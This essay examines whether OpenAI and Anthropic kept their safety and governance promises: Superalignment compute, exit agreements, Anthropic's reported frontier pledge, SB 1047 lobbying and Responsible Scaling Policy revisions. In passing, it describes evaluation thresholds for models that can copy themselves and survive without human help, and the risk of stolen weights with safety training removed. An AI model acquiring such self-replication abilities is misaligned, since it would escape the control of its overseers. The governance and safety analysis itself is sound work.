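In July 2023, four months before the board crisis, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher, would lead it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be spread over four years. For a frontier lab this is a sacrifice, because the same chips could train or run a product. Zvi, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, called it "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower", though he was deeply sceptical of the team's research plan. (Zvi Mowshowitz writes a widely read newsletter on AI.)

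A close reader could already have seen that the promise was smaller than it sounded. The 20% was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and one forum writer pointed out that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total supply grew at that rate for four years, it would be about 311 times as large, and 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than a thousandth of the 2027 amount.

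Outsiders could not see whether the team was getting even that. Kahn (2024), investigating for Fortune in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to six people familiar with the team, who all said it had never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share of the regular budget, which OpenAI reset every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. One source said that nobody had ever defined the promise, so it might have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth.

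That vagueness gives OpenAI a possible defence. Less than a year had passed, and if OpenAI planned to deliver most of the computing in the fourth year, it had not yet broken its promise. OpenAI did not make this argument to Kahn, and did not respond to questions. By then it could hardly have kept the promise in its original form, because it had closed the team in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and moved the remaining members elsewhere in the company.

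Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after the attempt to remove Altman, when the team lost Sutskever's influence within the company. Another said it had been there from the start, in which case OpenAI may never have taken the pledge seriously. If the shortage came later, the power struggle may have caused it.

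Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They described an approach that relied more on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theories about controlling future ones. That approach is defensible, but it was not what OpenAI had promised in 2023.

### The exit agreements

In the same month, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on the terms OpenAI set for people who left. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the company had since at least 2017 asked departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it.

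Suppose an engineer leaves OpenAI in 2022 with $2 million of vested equity, a stake in the company that she has already earned as pay. OpenAI gives her a separation agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which forbids her to criticise the company for the rest of her life. Hasnain, a blogger who quoted Piper's second report, reproduces the wording of a termination letter under which she must sign a release within 60 days to "retain" her units. If she refuses, she stands to lose the $2 million. If she signs and later criticises OpenAI, she can still lose it and may also owe unlimited damages. She can't warn anyone about the arrangement, because even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it, according to Piper's first report, as quoted by the software developer Willison.

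One forum writer thought the agreement was probably unenforceable, because contract law does not generally let one side spring new terms on the other without giving something in return. The writer had not seen the contracts and was not relying on California law. Few people in the engineer's position would risk most of their savings to find out.

This made the silence of former staff almost worthless as evidence. Goldman's point about agreement applies here too. Silence is evidence that people are satisfied only if satisfied people are more likely to stay silent than unhappy ones. Suppose that, with no agreement, 90% of contented leavers and 50% of unhappy ones would say nothing critical in public. One person's silence then multiplies the odds that they are content by 1.8. If the agreement raises those figures to 99% and 95%, the multiplier falls to about 1.04. The secrecy made this worse,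 because outsiders who didn't know about the agreements kept treating silence as evidence. Praise was also misleading, since the agreements still allowed it.

A few people spoke anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left without accepting the extra obligations, said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". Kahn's sources on the computing shortage would talk only anonymously, and some feared losing their equity.

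Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a post in which he said that the provision should never have been in any document, that he was embarrassed, and that he had not known about it but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Also in 2019, OpenAI created its for-profit company, which, unlike the nonprofit, could reward staff with equity.

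Piper then obtained company documents signed by Altman and Kwon. Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day condition. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know. They show only that he signed papers connected with these terms, and chief executives sign many things they have not read closely. But ignorance would be a poor excuse, because the clause applied to the whole company for about five years and stopped people from complaining about the leadership.

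Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May 2024 OpenAI released most former employees from the clauses and told them it would not cancel their vested equity. Sceptics pointed out that the release did not cover everyone, and that anyone still bound could not say so. Anthropic turned out to have used similar agreements with some departing employees.

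### Should 80,000 Hours advertise its jobs?

80,000 Hours is an EA nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a popular job board. About a month after news of the exit agreements broke, a member of the community publicly urged it to stop listing jobs at OpenAI. The critic argued that OpenAI had been manipulative and reckless and had neglected serious safety work, so EA organisations should not go out of their way to send it free resources. The critic accepted that some people might still have good reasons to work there, and would have dropped Anthropic too, but thought that case less clear.

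The manager of 80,000 Hours' job board agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative, and the manager had lost confidence in its commitment to safety. But the board existed to show people jobs where they could work on important problems or build useful skills, not to endorse employers, and it included organisations whose missions the manager disagreed with. Since the news, 80,000 Hours had restricted its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work.

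The restriction answered part of the complaint. If OpenAI was going to build dangerous systems anyway, it was better to have competent people guarding them. But several readers had asked for warnings, and one was amazed that the listings carried none about OpenAI's record on safety or its treatment of employees. An earlier Twitter poll suggests that such warnings were needed. Of 140 people who voted, 55% had not known that the board mixed high-impact jobs with jobs meant only to build skills, and thought the distinction important. The voters were not a random sample, but a disclaimer in an organisation's FAQ is not enough to stop readers from treating a listing as a recommendation. 80,000 Hours changed the board in 2023 in response to that complaint, but in August 2026 the same critic again judged it misleading.

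Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, was blunter about OpenAI a year after the dispute. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an episode recorded in July 2025, he said that OpenAI had made "a tonne of wonderful promises" between its founding and 2019 and had lived up to "maybe like 40%" of them. He felt somewhat duped. He gave no list of promises or method of scoring them, so the figure is only an impression, but it is notable because 80,000 Hours had helped to send people to OpenAI.

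Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, would not discuss what had happened at OpenAI. In general, he said, anyone who trusts an AI company because of a governance mechanism or a written pledge is heading for disappointment.

### Did early support buy influence?

Open Philanthropy's defenders have a reasonable answer to the charge that it helped to build a dangerous company. A forum commenter who had looked into the history and discussed it with Karnofsky saw no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. With less money, it would probably have raised funds and created the for-profit company sooner. Another commenter replied that AI research depends partly on luck, so extra money buys extra attempts at the result that attracts a huge investor. That is true, but the founders had pledged $1 billion, so the $30 million grant is unlikely to have made much difference.

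There is also little evidence that the grant did much good. Open Philanthropy had said it would ask whether the partnership produced concrete differences in what OpenAI did. The same commenter credited Karnofsky with making room for safety concerns and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. That may well have been valuable, but it is hard to check and falls short of a concrete difference. Karnofsky held his board seat for only a few years and left before the crisis of 2023. He was on the board in 2019, when OpenAI began making equity conditional on silence. There is no public evidence that he knew about the clause, and if he didn't, Open Philanthropy learned much less about the company from the seat than it had hoped.

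OpenAI's general direction was easier to predict than the details. Nobody outside could have guessed at the secret clauses or the refused requests for computing power, and one commenter who listed such warning signs in 2024 noted that most of them had been unknown a year before. But Hoffman explained in April 2017 how the grant would lend OpenAI credibility it had not earned, and from 2019 everybody knew that it had investors to satisfy. Supporters could have kept working with OpenAI while trusting it less, for example by asking to see its exit paperwork or how it would count the 20%.

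Journalists and lawyers uncovered most of what the community now knows about OpenAI. In June 2025 two watchdog nonprofits gathered much of it into "The OpenAI Files", which drew on legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts (Nolan, 2025).

### The structure in 2026

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its nonprofit into a minority shareholder that would have no control over the business and would fund health care, education and science. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, rejected the plan. In October 2025 they approved a compromise. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against the original plan, explained the terms of the compromise in *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded that November.

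The business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of it and can appoint and dismiss its directors, though two-thirds of the other investors can also dismiss a director. The charitable mission legally takes priority over profit only on safety and security. A four-member safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model. The attorneys general receive regular briefings. OpenAI has kept its charter, including the "stop and assist" clause.

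In return, the nonprofit gave up the exclusive control it was supposed to have over AGI once OpenAI built it. The company can now sell AGI like any other product. Microsoft's rights to the technology, which would have ended when AGI was built, now last until 2032. Whitmer thought the result far better than the 2024 proposal but "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been".

The safety committee's power may prove weaker than it looks, as the old board's power to dismiss Altman did. In late 2025 its members were four part-time volunteers with no permanent staff, and Whitmer worried that they would not dare to block a product worth billions. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reported that most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to hold to its mission, and that the Foundation still had no executive director by mid-2026.

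The OpenAI Foundation has about $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its 2025 grants at about $41 million, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. Most of the wealth is on paper, and the restructuring had happened only two months before the year ended, but the head of one California foundation, quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, still called the first round of grants "embarrassingly small".

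## Anthropic's reported promise not to push the frontier

Many people who had lost faith in OpenAI put their hopes in Anthropic instead. In his 80,000 Hours interview with Karnofsky, Rob Wiblin said he didn't want to be tricked again. He had some reason to worry, because some of the early goodwill towards Anthropic rested on a promise the company apparently never published. Several people who talked to its leaders came away believing Anthropic would build powerful models for safety research but would not "push the frontier" by releasing one ahead of its competitors' models.

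### What people heard and what Anthropic published

Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants, was an early investor in Anthropic. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), a forum post about a later model, Dario Amodei gave Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". At least one other forum writer remembers reading Moskovitz's own statement before it disappeared from the web.

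Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist known for his writing on AI, talked to Amodei at some length in late October 2022. He understood that Anthropic would spend heavily on ever larger models and study them in private, but would give the public access only to second-best ones. It would wait for a competitor to release something better before catching up, so that it could stay relevant without speeding up the race. Gwern thought the first two versions of Claude fitted this policy, since Claude 2 was substantially weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4.

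In a third, second-hand account, Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, reports that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive and early investor, came away with the same impression as Moskovitz. Samin is the only source for this, and he keeps most of his informants secret. Someone else recalled an employee saying that Anthropic meant to stay 18 or 24 months behind the frontier, but the employee later denied saying it.

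Anthropic's published statements were more careful. In a March 2023 essay on its views about AI safety, it argued that some safety methods only work on large models, so researchers who care about safety need access to such models. It also said it wanted to avoid speeding up the release of dangerous technology. It gave the example of the first Claude, which it had trained in spring 2022 and held back from the public until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. On a podcast the same month, Amodei said that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build models far bigger than other organisations were building, and that it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". These statements don't rule out releasing the best model in the world, but anyone who had already heard the private version of the promise would probably have taken them as confirmation.

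### The release of Claude 3 Opus

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. It announced that Opus beat its peers on most common benchmarks, and said it was working to "push the boundaries of AI capabilities". It now hypothesised that being at the frontier was the best way to steer AI towards good outcomes. Willison, in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, called the release "a really big deal" because no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4 in the year since GPT-4's release. He noted that Anthropic had reported the scores itself.

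It is less clear that Opus was ahead. Anthropic had compared it mainly with the original GPT-4 of March 2023. A forum writer gathered the scores of later versions and found that GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on every benchmark where both had a result. Anthropic had conceded in a footnote to its announcement that engineers had reported higher scores for GPT-4 Turbo. Another early sceptic, however, used Opus for a full day of work and decided that it did advance the frontier "at least a little".

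So Anthropic might have kept the literal terms of its promise, if it made one. A commenter on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* suggested that the company may have an internal definition of "meaningfully" that its releases satisfy. But Anthropic advertised Opus as the most intelligent model on the market. In *Anthropic AI made the right call* (2024), a forum discussion of the release, one participant was inclined not to treat marketing as the company's considered view. Another replied that nobody can hold an organisation to account if its public statements don't count as evidence. The second participant is surely right about this case, since a company can't tell customers that it leads the field while telling its early supporters otherwise.

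Staff mostly answered that there had been no promise to break. When a forum writer known as Raemon raised Moskovitz's account with several employees at a social event, some said that staying behind the frontier had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been something they were generally trying to do a couple of years earlier. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, wrote in *Anthropic AI made the right call* that he had talked regularly to many of the company's senior staff before he joined, and none of them had told him anything of the kind. He had heard the rumour only once, from someone outside Anthropic who had heard it from another outsider. He attributed it to an honest miscommunication that was then distorted as people repeated it.

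A critic replied that a different Anthropic employee had confidently described the idea as widespread in 2022, the year before Hubinger joined. Hubinger already knew of that remark and thought the critic had misread it. He thought the widespread talk had been about timing releases carefully, and he had always taken it as general thoughts about strategy. Another participant, who had asked more people about it, offered to bet against his explanation.

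### Six explanations

The first column below lists six things Raemon said might have happened, and the second gives evidence that would favour each one.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Gwern read too much into what Amodei said | Notes from the meetings that record hopes but no promise |
| Amodei explained himself badly | Similar confusion among people who had no money or influence to offer, and a quick correction once he heard of it |
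| He meant it and later changed his mind | Release plans from 2022 that match Gwern's account, and later plans that drop the idea |
| He kept it vague on purpose, to reassure people | Warmer language for investors than for others, or messages showing that he knew they had misunderstood |
| He lied | Plans from the same months to release the best model Anthropic could build |
| He was deceiving himself | Sincere private plans to hold back, alongside decisions that already made holding back impossible |

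Almost none of this evidence is public, but some explanations fit what is known better than others. Moskovitz and Gwern each talked to Amodei directly, so distortion through retelling can't fully explain their accounts. If one listener in five would mistake vague remarks about caution for a promise, two listeners would both do so only one time in 25, assuming their mistakes were independent. They probably weren't independent, because Amodei may have used the same phrases with both men. And if he had the same conversation with fifty people, about ten would have misunderstood him, and those ten are the ones who would have complained in 2024.

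The dates suggest that Anthropic changed its mind. Gwern's conversation took place a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which turned AI into a commercial race. One commenter infers that Anthropic intended to stay at the frontier without pushing it until 2022, then dropped the idea around the time of ChatGPT's release. If so, both Gwern's account and that of the employees who remembered a strategy but no commitment would be accurate.

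The argument that Anthropic lied outright relies mainly on a leaked pitch to investors, in which the company predicted that those with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". One reader concluded that if Amodei was promising investors an unbeatable lead while promising Moskovitz not to seek one, he must have been lying to one of them. Gwern, who had more reason than most to feel misled, didn't see a contradiction. He pointed out that a company can be far ahead of newcomers without releasing its best model, and that two firms can share a market for years, as Intel and AMD have done with processors. His critic found it hard to believe that investors would pay billions for a company that had promised never to sell a better product than its main competitor. Gwern replied that OpenAI had raised even more after telling investors to think of their money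 as a donation.

Raemon concluded that the exact explanation matters less than it seems. Even innocent confusion is serious when the person causing it is raising huge sums to build something dangerous, and most of the other explanations would also give people reason to discount Amodei's later reassurances. This is a little harsh if Amodei changed his mind for good reasons, but in that case Anthropic should have told the people relying on the old plan, and it had many chances to do so. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* complains that the company still had not clarified its position months after the argument over Opus.

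Anyone who buys Anthropic shares today has less reason to be confused about whether the company will hold back. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus for the company's planned stock market listing, Mowshowitz (TheZvi) concludes that Anthropic will slow frontier AI development only if the whole industry does.

### Samin's charges

In November 2025 Samin made the broken promise the first item in a long post arguing that Anthropic was untrustworthy and would remain so unless its governance changed. He addressed it mainly to Anthropic's staff, whom he asked to write down in advance what evidence would make them leave. The post combines public documents, information from anonymous sources and Samin's own inferences, and these deserve very different amounts of trust. (It also covers changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling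 on its safety commitments* had criticised that May.)

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company who choose some of its directors. Samin said he suspected that these directors might be unable to dismiss the chief executive, depending on the terms of an investors' agreement that Anthropic had not published.

The prospectus has since settled part of the question. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (2026) explains that the trust can't dismiss Amodei itself but can elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many shares other people buy. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), each founder who stays gets one vote on how to use that block. TheZvi adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Samin had worried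 most about pressure from investors, who have little formal power under the new structure. The structure does much less to protect Anthropic from a mistake that its founders and staff make together.

Samin also found no evidence that Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder the trust had put on the board, cared much about the risk of an AI catastrophe. That is weak evidence, since directors don't have to make their concerns public. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Hastings is now the lead independent director, and that the board's safety and risk committee consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official. TheZvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic declined to comment to KSL. Its filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

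A leaked memo from Amodei to staff documents Anthropic's pursuit of money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that the prospect of further investment would give these governments some soft power over the company. He proposed to see how much Anthropic could raise without accepting conditions, and then to "hold firm if they ask". Samin's most damaging claim about governance is that the wording of the scaling policy plays no part in the leadership's real decisions, so violations of it don't matter. He attributes this to people familiar with the leaders' thinking, and outsiders can't check it.

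California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have made the developers of the largest AI models write safety plans and follow them, and would have let the state sue those who didn't. A year earlier, Amodei had told the US Senate that the law should require tests and audits while companies train their models, and should stop them from releasing models that fail. In a letter about the bill, Anthropic nevertheless asked California to drop the provisions for enforcement before any harm had occurred and to concentrate on holding companies responsible for "actual catastrophes". It also opposed a new state agency to set and audit safety standards.

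Anthropic's reason was that nobody yet knew what good practice looked like. Its leaders had spent months drafting their own safety policy, and applying it to a single product had uncovered many ambiguities. This is a reasonable argument against writing detailed rules into law, but a weaker one against checking whether a company follows its own rules, which Anthropic also opposed. Raemon also thought it inconsistent for Anthropic to say it was too early to regulate safety plans because nobody knew how to write a good one, yet want a company's liability after a catastrophe to depend on how good its plan had been.

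By Samin's count, the legislature fully accepted five of the nine changes Anthropic had asked for and partly accepted three. Anthropic then wrote the governor a mildly favourable letter but did not formally support the bill, which he vetoed. Samin infers that Anthropic withheld formal support so that it could tell Amazon, a major investor, that it had not supported the bill while telling its own staff that it had. He also infers that Anthropic fought a rule requiring checks on cloud computing customers because the rule would have affected Amazon.

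Samin also says that Anthropic tried to kill the bill, and that only pressure from its staff made it behave better than other AI companies. The second claim comes from his anonymous sources. For the first, he also cites a public example, proposed amendments that would have sent the bill through more committees, each of which could have stopped it. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, called this "a cynical procedural move straight out of Big Tech's playbook". A spokesperson replied that Anthropic wanted to refocus the bill on frontier safety and away from methods that couldn't adapt to a fast-moving technology.

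A member of Anthropic's alignment team responded to the accusations under Samin's post. He said it was "complicated" whether Anthropic had watered the bill down, because he thought it had tried to turn a strong bill with no chance of passing into a weaker one that might pass. He rejected the other two claims as false. One sceptical reader asked how Anthropic could have been so sure that the original bill would fail, when its own support might have helped. The weaker version was vetoed, but that doesn't settle whether the original would have failed with Anthropic's support.

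The best documented of Samin's charges concerns non-disparagement agreements. Anthropic offered some departing employees severance agreements that forbade them to criticise the company or to reveal that they had promised not to. OpenAI's similar agreements became a scandal in May 2024, but Anthropic said nothing publicly about its own until Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, disclosed them that July.

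Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that Anthropic had already recognised that routine use of such agreements conflicted with its mission and had been removing them. He promised not to enforce the old ones against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. He also said that people who had signed were free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" on this point. Habryka called that a lie, because the agreements he had seen were clear and required secrecy. Neel Nanda, a former employee, confirmed that his own agreement had explicitly forbidden him to mention it, and said Anthropic had since released him.

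McCandlish's description was therefore wrong about at least one agreement. This doesn't show that he knew it was wrong, which Habryka assumes in calling it a "lie". Anthropic's practice seems milder than OpenAI's, because it attached the promise to severance pay and not to equity already earned. But it still made the silence of former staff harder to interpret. Samin, again the only source, adds that at least one employee objected to the clause and that Anthropic refused to change it.

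Some of Samin's other claims are hard to assess even in principle. He reports that the co-founder Jack Clark pushed a congressman in December 2024 to override state AI laws. A commenter pointed out that this would mean little if the congressman was already planning to do so and Clark was only discussing it with him. Samin also printed a statement about Anthropic's strategy as a quotation from an employee, when it was Raemon's memory of a conversation. He removed it and apologised after readers found the mistake.

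### Ngo asks for a standard

Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, agreed that Anthropic had done "various shady things" and that somebody should collect the evidence in one place. But he thought Samin was trying more to lower people's trust in Anthropic than to find out what was going on there. In Ngo's view, a good critic names a standard of behaviour and shows that the organisation fell short of it. He thought calling Anthropic "untrustworthy" didn't do this, because it was unclear whether the comparison was with other AI companies, companies in general or some ideal. He advised readers to treat Samin's post as a collection of links and ignore most of the commentary.

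When Samin asked for an example, Ngo chose the claim that Anthropic was now about as focused on selling products as OpenAI was. To know that, he said, you would have to compare how the two companies divide their staff, computing power and executives' time, and he couldn't tell whether Samin had done so. He would have preferred a few charges with solid proof. He admitted that his standard makes criticism harder, and that the community had historically been too ready to trust the labs. But he thought outsiders underestimate how many things a lab's leaders have to handle at once, and how easily even trustworthy people get a few of them wrong.

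Ngo declared that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares. He is also friends with Habryka, whom Samin had criticised in an earlier post, and with the founders of a biotech company that Samin had also criticised. He had recently donated to Habryka's organisation. The shares could bias him either way, since Anthropic competes with OpenAI but distrust of one lab easily spreads to others. His friendships give him a clearer reason to think badly of Samin. He also speculated about Samin's background, which annoyed several readers and distracted from a good argument.

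Samin replied that a blunt conclusion can be accurate, and that a system with many parts can still be untrustworthy as a whole. Another reader thought Samin's motives were irrelevant, because people need to know whether the lab will keep its commitments when it has a reason not to.

Ngo's test is a good one, and some of the charges pass it. A company should not secretly pay people who know about its safety work to keep quiet, and Anthropic accepted that standard when it said the practice in its severance agreements conflicted with its mission. On SB 1047, the obvious standard is Amodei's testimony to the Senate, and Anthropic's lobbying fell well short of it. For the frontier promise, a fair standard is that a company should tell its backers when it abandons a plan they relied on. Anthropic seems to have failed this too, though the facts are less certain. The claims about Amazon and the leaders'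 real intentions don't pass, at least on the evidence Samin published.

### Can anyone trust a company?

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research called it "sort of a type error" to trust or distrust Anthropic, because the company is made up of executives, employees, directors, trustees and investors, who all influence different things it does. He thought that when people talk about trusting Anthropic, they are usually really deciding whether to make it more powerful, for example by going to work on its models.

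Shlegeris thought most of Anthropic's staff trust the company too much, and that taking its leaders at their word makes staff worse at thinking about AI risk. He thought the leaders had been either dishonest about whether they would push the frontier or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour. But he thought pushing it was probably good for the world, and that things would have gone worse if safety-minded staff had successfully resisted. His biggest worry was that the leaders might keep building in cases where the evidence is ambiguous and he would stop, because they are much less afraid than he is that AI systems will turn out to have dangerous goals.

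One commenter answered that people trust and distrust collective bodies all the time. A government can break a treaty even if every minister is honest, and it still makes sense to ask whether that government keeps its treaties. Shlegeris replied that he didn't really disagree, apart from how to read some of Samin's evidence. Shlegeris's point is still useful to someone choosing a job, who needs to know which people at Anthropic control the relevant decision and what they want. Another commenter thought a conspiracy was very unlikely in a company full of people who had quit OpenAI in protest, and suggested looking for ordinary failures such as biased beliefs, selective reporting and tasks that nobody finished. Samin said this was closer to his own view than coordinated deceit was.

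Shlegeris argued that second-guessing the leaders well takes a lot of time and knowledge, so most staff reasonably get on with their jobs, and that they might do better to leave the judgement to somebody with fewer conflicts of interest. A second critic replied that people who devote their working lives to a company have a duty to find out whether it is doing harm, and that the staff already know enough to start asking. Both can be right if a trusted outsider does the checking, though that person would need access to more than public documents.

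The same critic asked for the argument that advancing the frontier was good. *Anthropic AI made the right call* gives one version. If OpenAI alone had the best model, it could charge high prices and attract most of the investment in the field. With several equally good companies, investors would split their money and expect lower profits, so each company would have less to spend on its next model. Sceptics in an earlier discussion doubted that Anthropic's fundraising had made it harder for OpenAI to raise money, and the large sums both have raised since suggest they were right.

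Several readers suspected that the whole quarrel depends on how likely people think a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks the risk is low can welcome a fairly careful company at the front of the race, while someone who thinks it is very high wants everybody to stop and sees even a slightly more honest company as another competitor. This probably explains much of the disagreement over whether Anthropic does good, but the broken assurances should still bother both groups.

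### Karnofsky's whole record

Four months before Samin's post, Karnofsky had offered a different way to judge Anthropic. He said on 80,000 Hours that AI companies would be unwise to make ironclad promises, because the situation changes so fast that a promise may later look like a mistake. He recommended that people look at everything a company has done, compare it with other companies that are trying to win, give more weight to its decisions than to its words, and then make a bet. He would give a potential recruit a list of 20 ways Anthropic had acted more responsibly than its competitors. He thought anyone could do this from the news, without inside knowledge. He said that people who can't or don't want to make such a judgement should trust no AI company, and that they could still do excellent safety work.

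He was open about his job and his marriage, which gives him a large financial stake in Anthropic. He said he was "not exactly a neutral party" and that this was one reason he joined, since nobody would have seen him as independent at a nonprofit either. He also knows the founders extremely well, which he considers an advantage in judging them. It does help him know what they are like, but friends and relatives also find it hardest to think badly of someone.

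His advice would have protected Moskovitz and Gwern from disappointment. But it also excuses a company rather easily, because if promises are unwise, Anthropic's leaders should have avoided giving investors the impression that they had made one. Comparing Anthropic only with its competitors is also a low standard, and even Samin agrees that the other frontier labs are worse. One Effective Altruism Forum member who read Samin's post thought some of its evidence weakened Karnofsky's case for the company.

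A judgement of the whole record is also hard to prove wrong, because Karnofsky's 20 good deeds can always outweigh the latest bad one, particularly when an employee draws up the list. Most of the public has already settled on his other option. In August 2026 Amodei called the public's hostility to AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" (quoted in Willison, 2026) and said that ordinary people always suspect companies, governments and the tech industry of finding some new way to cheat them.

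Samin asks people who want to bet on Anthropic to decide in advance what would change their minds, which would make the bet more honest. The employee who graded Samin's accusations said he had already written down the red lines that would make him resign. But he didn't list them, and he supported his defence of the company with private information he couldn't share. One reader replied that this amounted to asking everyone to defer to him, which was fine as long as he said so.

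## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its revisions

If Anthropic promised to stay off the frontier, it did so in private conversation, and nobody has produced a record of what was said. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is much easier to check, because the old versions are still online and anyone can compare the company's past commitments with its current ones. Anthropic published the policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026, according to the changelog in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

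### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic (2023) aimed the policy at catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy's structure was based on biosafety levels, the US government's graded rules for handling dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) paired a set of dangerous abilities with the precautions required for them. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2 because the model showed early signs of such abilities but was too unreliable to add much risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

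Some of the precautions applied as soon as a model existed. Anthropic had to protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could copy them and remove the safety training. Other precautions applied to the model's use. Before releasing an ASL-3 model, for example, Anthropic had to have world-class experts try to get seriously dangerous help from it and confirm that they couldn't.

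In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models or delay their release if its models improved faster than its precautions. The company called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement that welcomed the British government's interest in such policies. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

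The threshold for self-copying shows how the parts fitted together. Anthropic drew up a list of tasks that a model would need to master in order to gather resources and survive in the real world. A model that succeeded at half of them overall would set off the alarm. Anthropic would run the tests every three months, and also each time a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. (Effective compute is roughly the computing power it would have taken to build the model without any improvement in training techniques.)

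Anthropic wanted its evaluations to give warning before a model became dangerous, with a sixfold safety margin in effective compute. Suppose a model with 100 units of effective compute falls just short of triggering the warning. The danger should then begin at about 600 units, and Anthropic would test again at 400. Even in this worst case, it would catch the model in time, though with little room to spare.

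If the ASL-3 security was ready, Anthropic would switch it on and continue training. Otherwise it would stop training and investigate. If the alarm was false, it could write better tests, amend the policy and resume. If the model was close to ASL-3, training would stay stopped until Anthropic had put the missing security in place. If the model was already far past the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and its senior executives would decide whether to delete them.

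Anthropic expected the policy's commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints". But it wrote the tests, ran them and judged the results itself. Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and nobody outside the company could enforce it.

### The first rewrite, October 2024

Three parts of the policy matter most for anyone who relied on it, and Anthropic changed the wording of all three.

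| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.0, October 2024 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next safety level | Anthropic will "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" | The ASL-4 thresholds are "forthcoming" | A fixed list of controls for future levels is "overly rigid" |
| Missing safeguards | Anthropic will "pause the scaling" or delay release | Anthropic will try temporary measures, and "pause training" of equally capable models if security falls short | Anthropic "cannot commit" on its own to what it recommends for the industry |
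| Careless rivals | Anthropic may loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency" | Anthropic "might decide to lower" its safeguards | Anthropic's duty to delay depends on its rivals |

Anthropic announced version 2.0 with a long list of changes. It demoted the self-copying threshold to a "checkpoint" that would lead only to further tests and preparation, because it now believed that self-copying ability at that level didn't require ASL-3 precautions. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had made its teams put frequent testing ahead of good testing. It also dropped the sixfold margin, since nobody could yet measure so precisely how close a model was to being dangerous.

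On the same occasion Anthropic (2026), whose page of policy updates goes back to 2024, admitted a few lapses. It had finished its latest tests three days late, which hardly matters, and had run some tests without basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. The second lapse is more serious because a badly tested model can look safer than it is, but Anthropic thought the risk was low.

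Karnofsky's case against ironclad promises holds up well for most of these revisions. A rule that forces people to rush tests is a mistake, and keeping it would have helped nobody. The new version was also stricter in places. Three months after Habryka disclosed Anthropic's secret severance terms, the company added a commitment not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop anyone from raising safety concerns.

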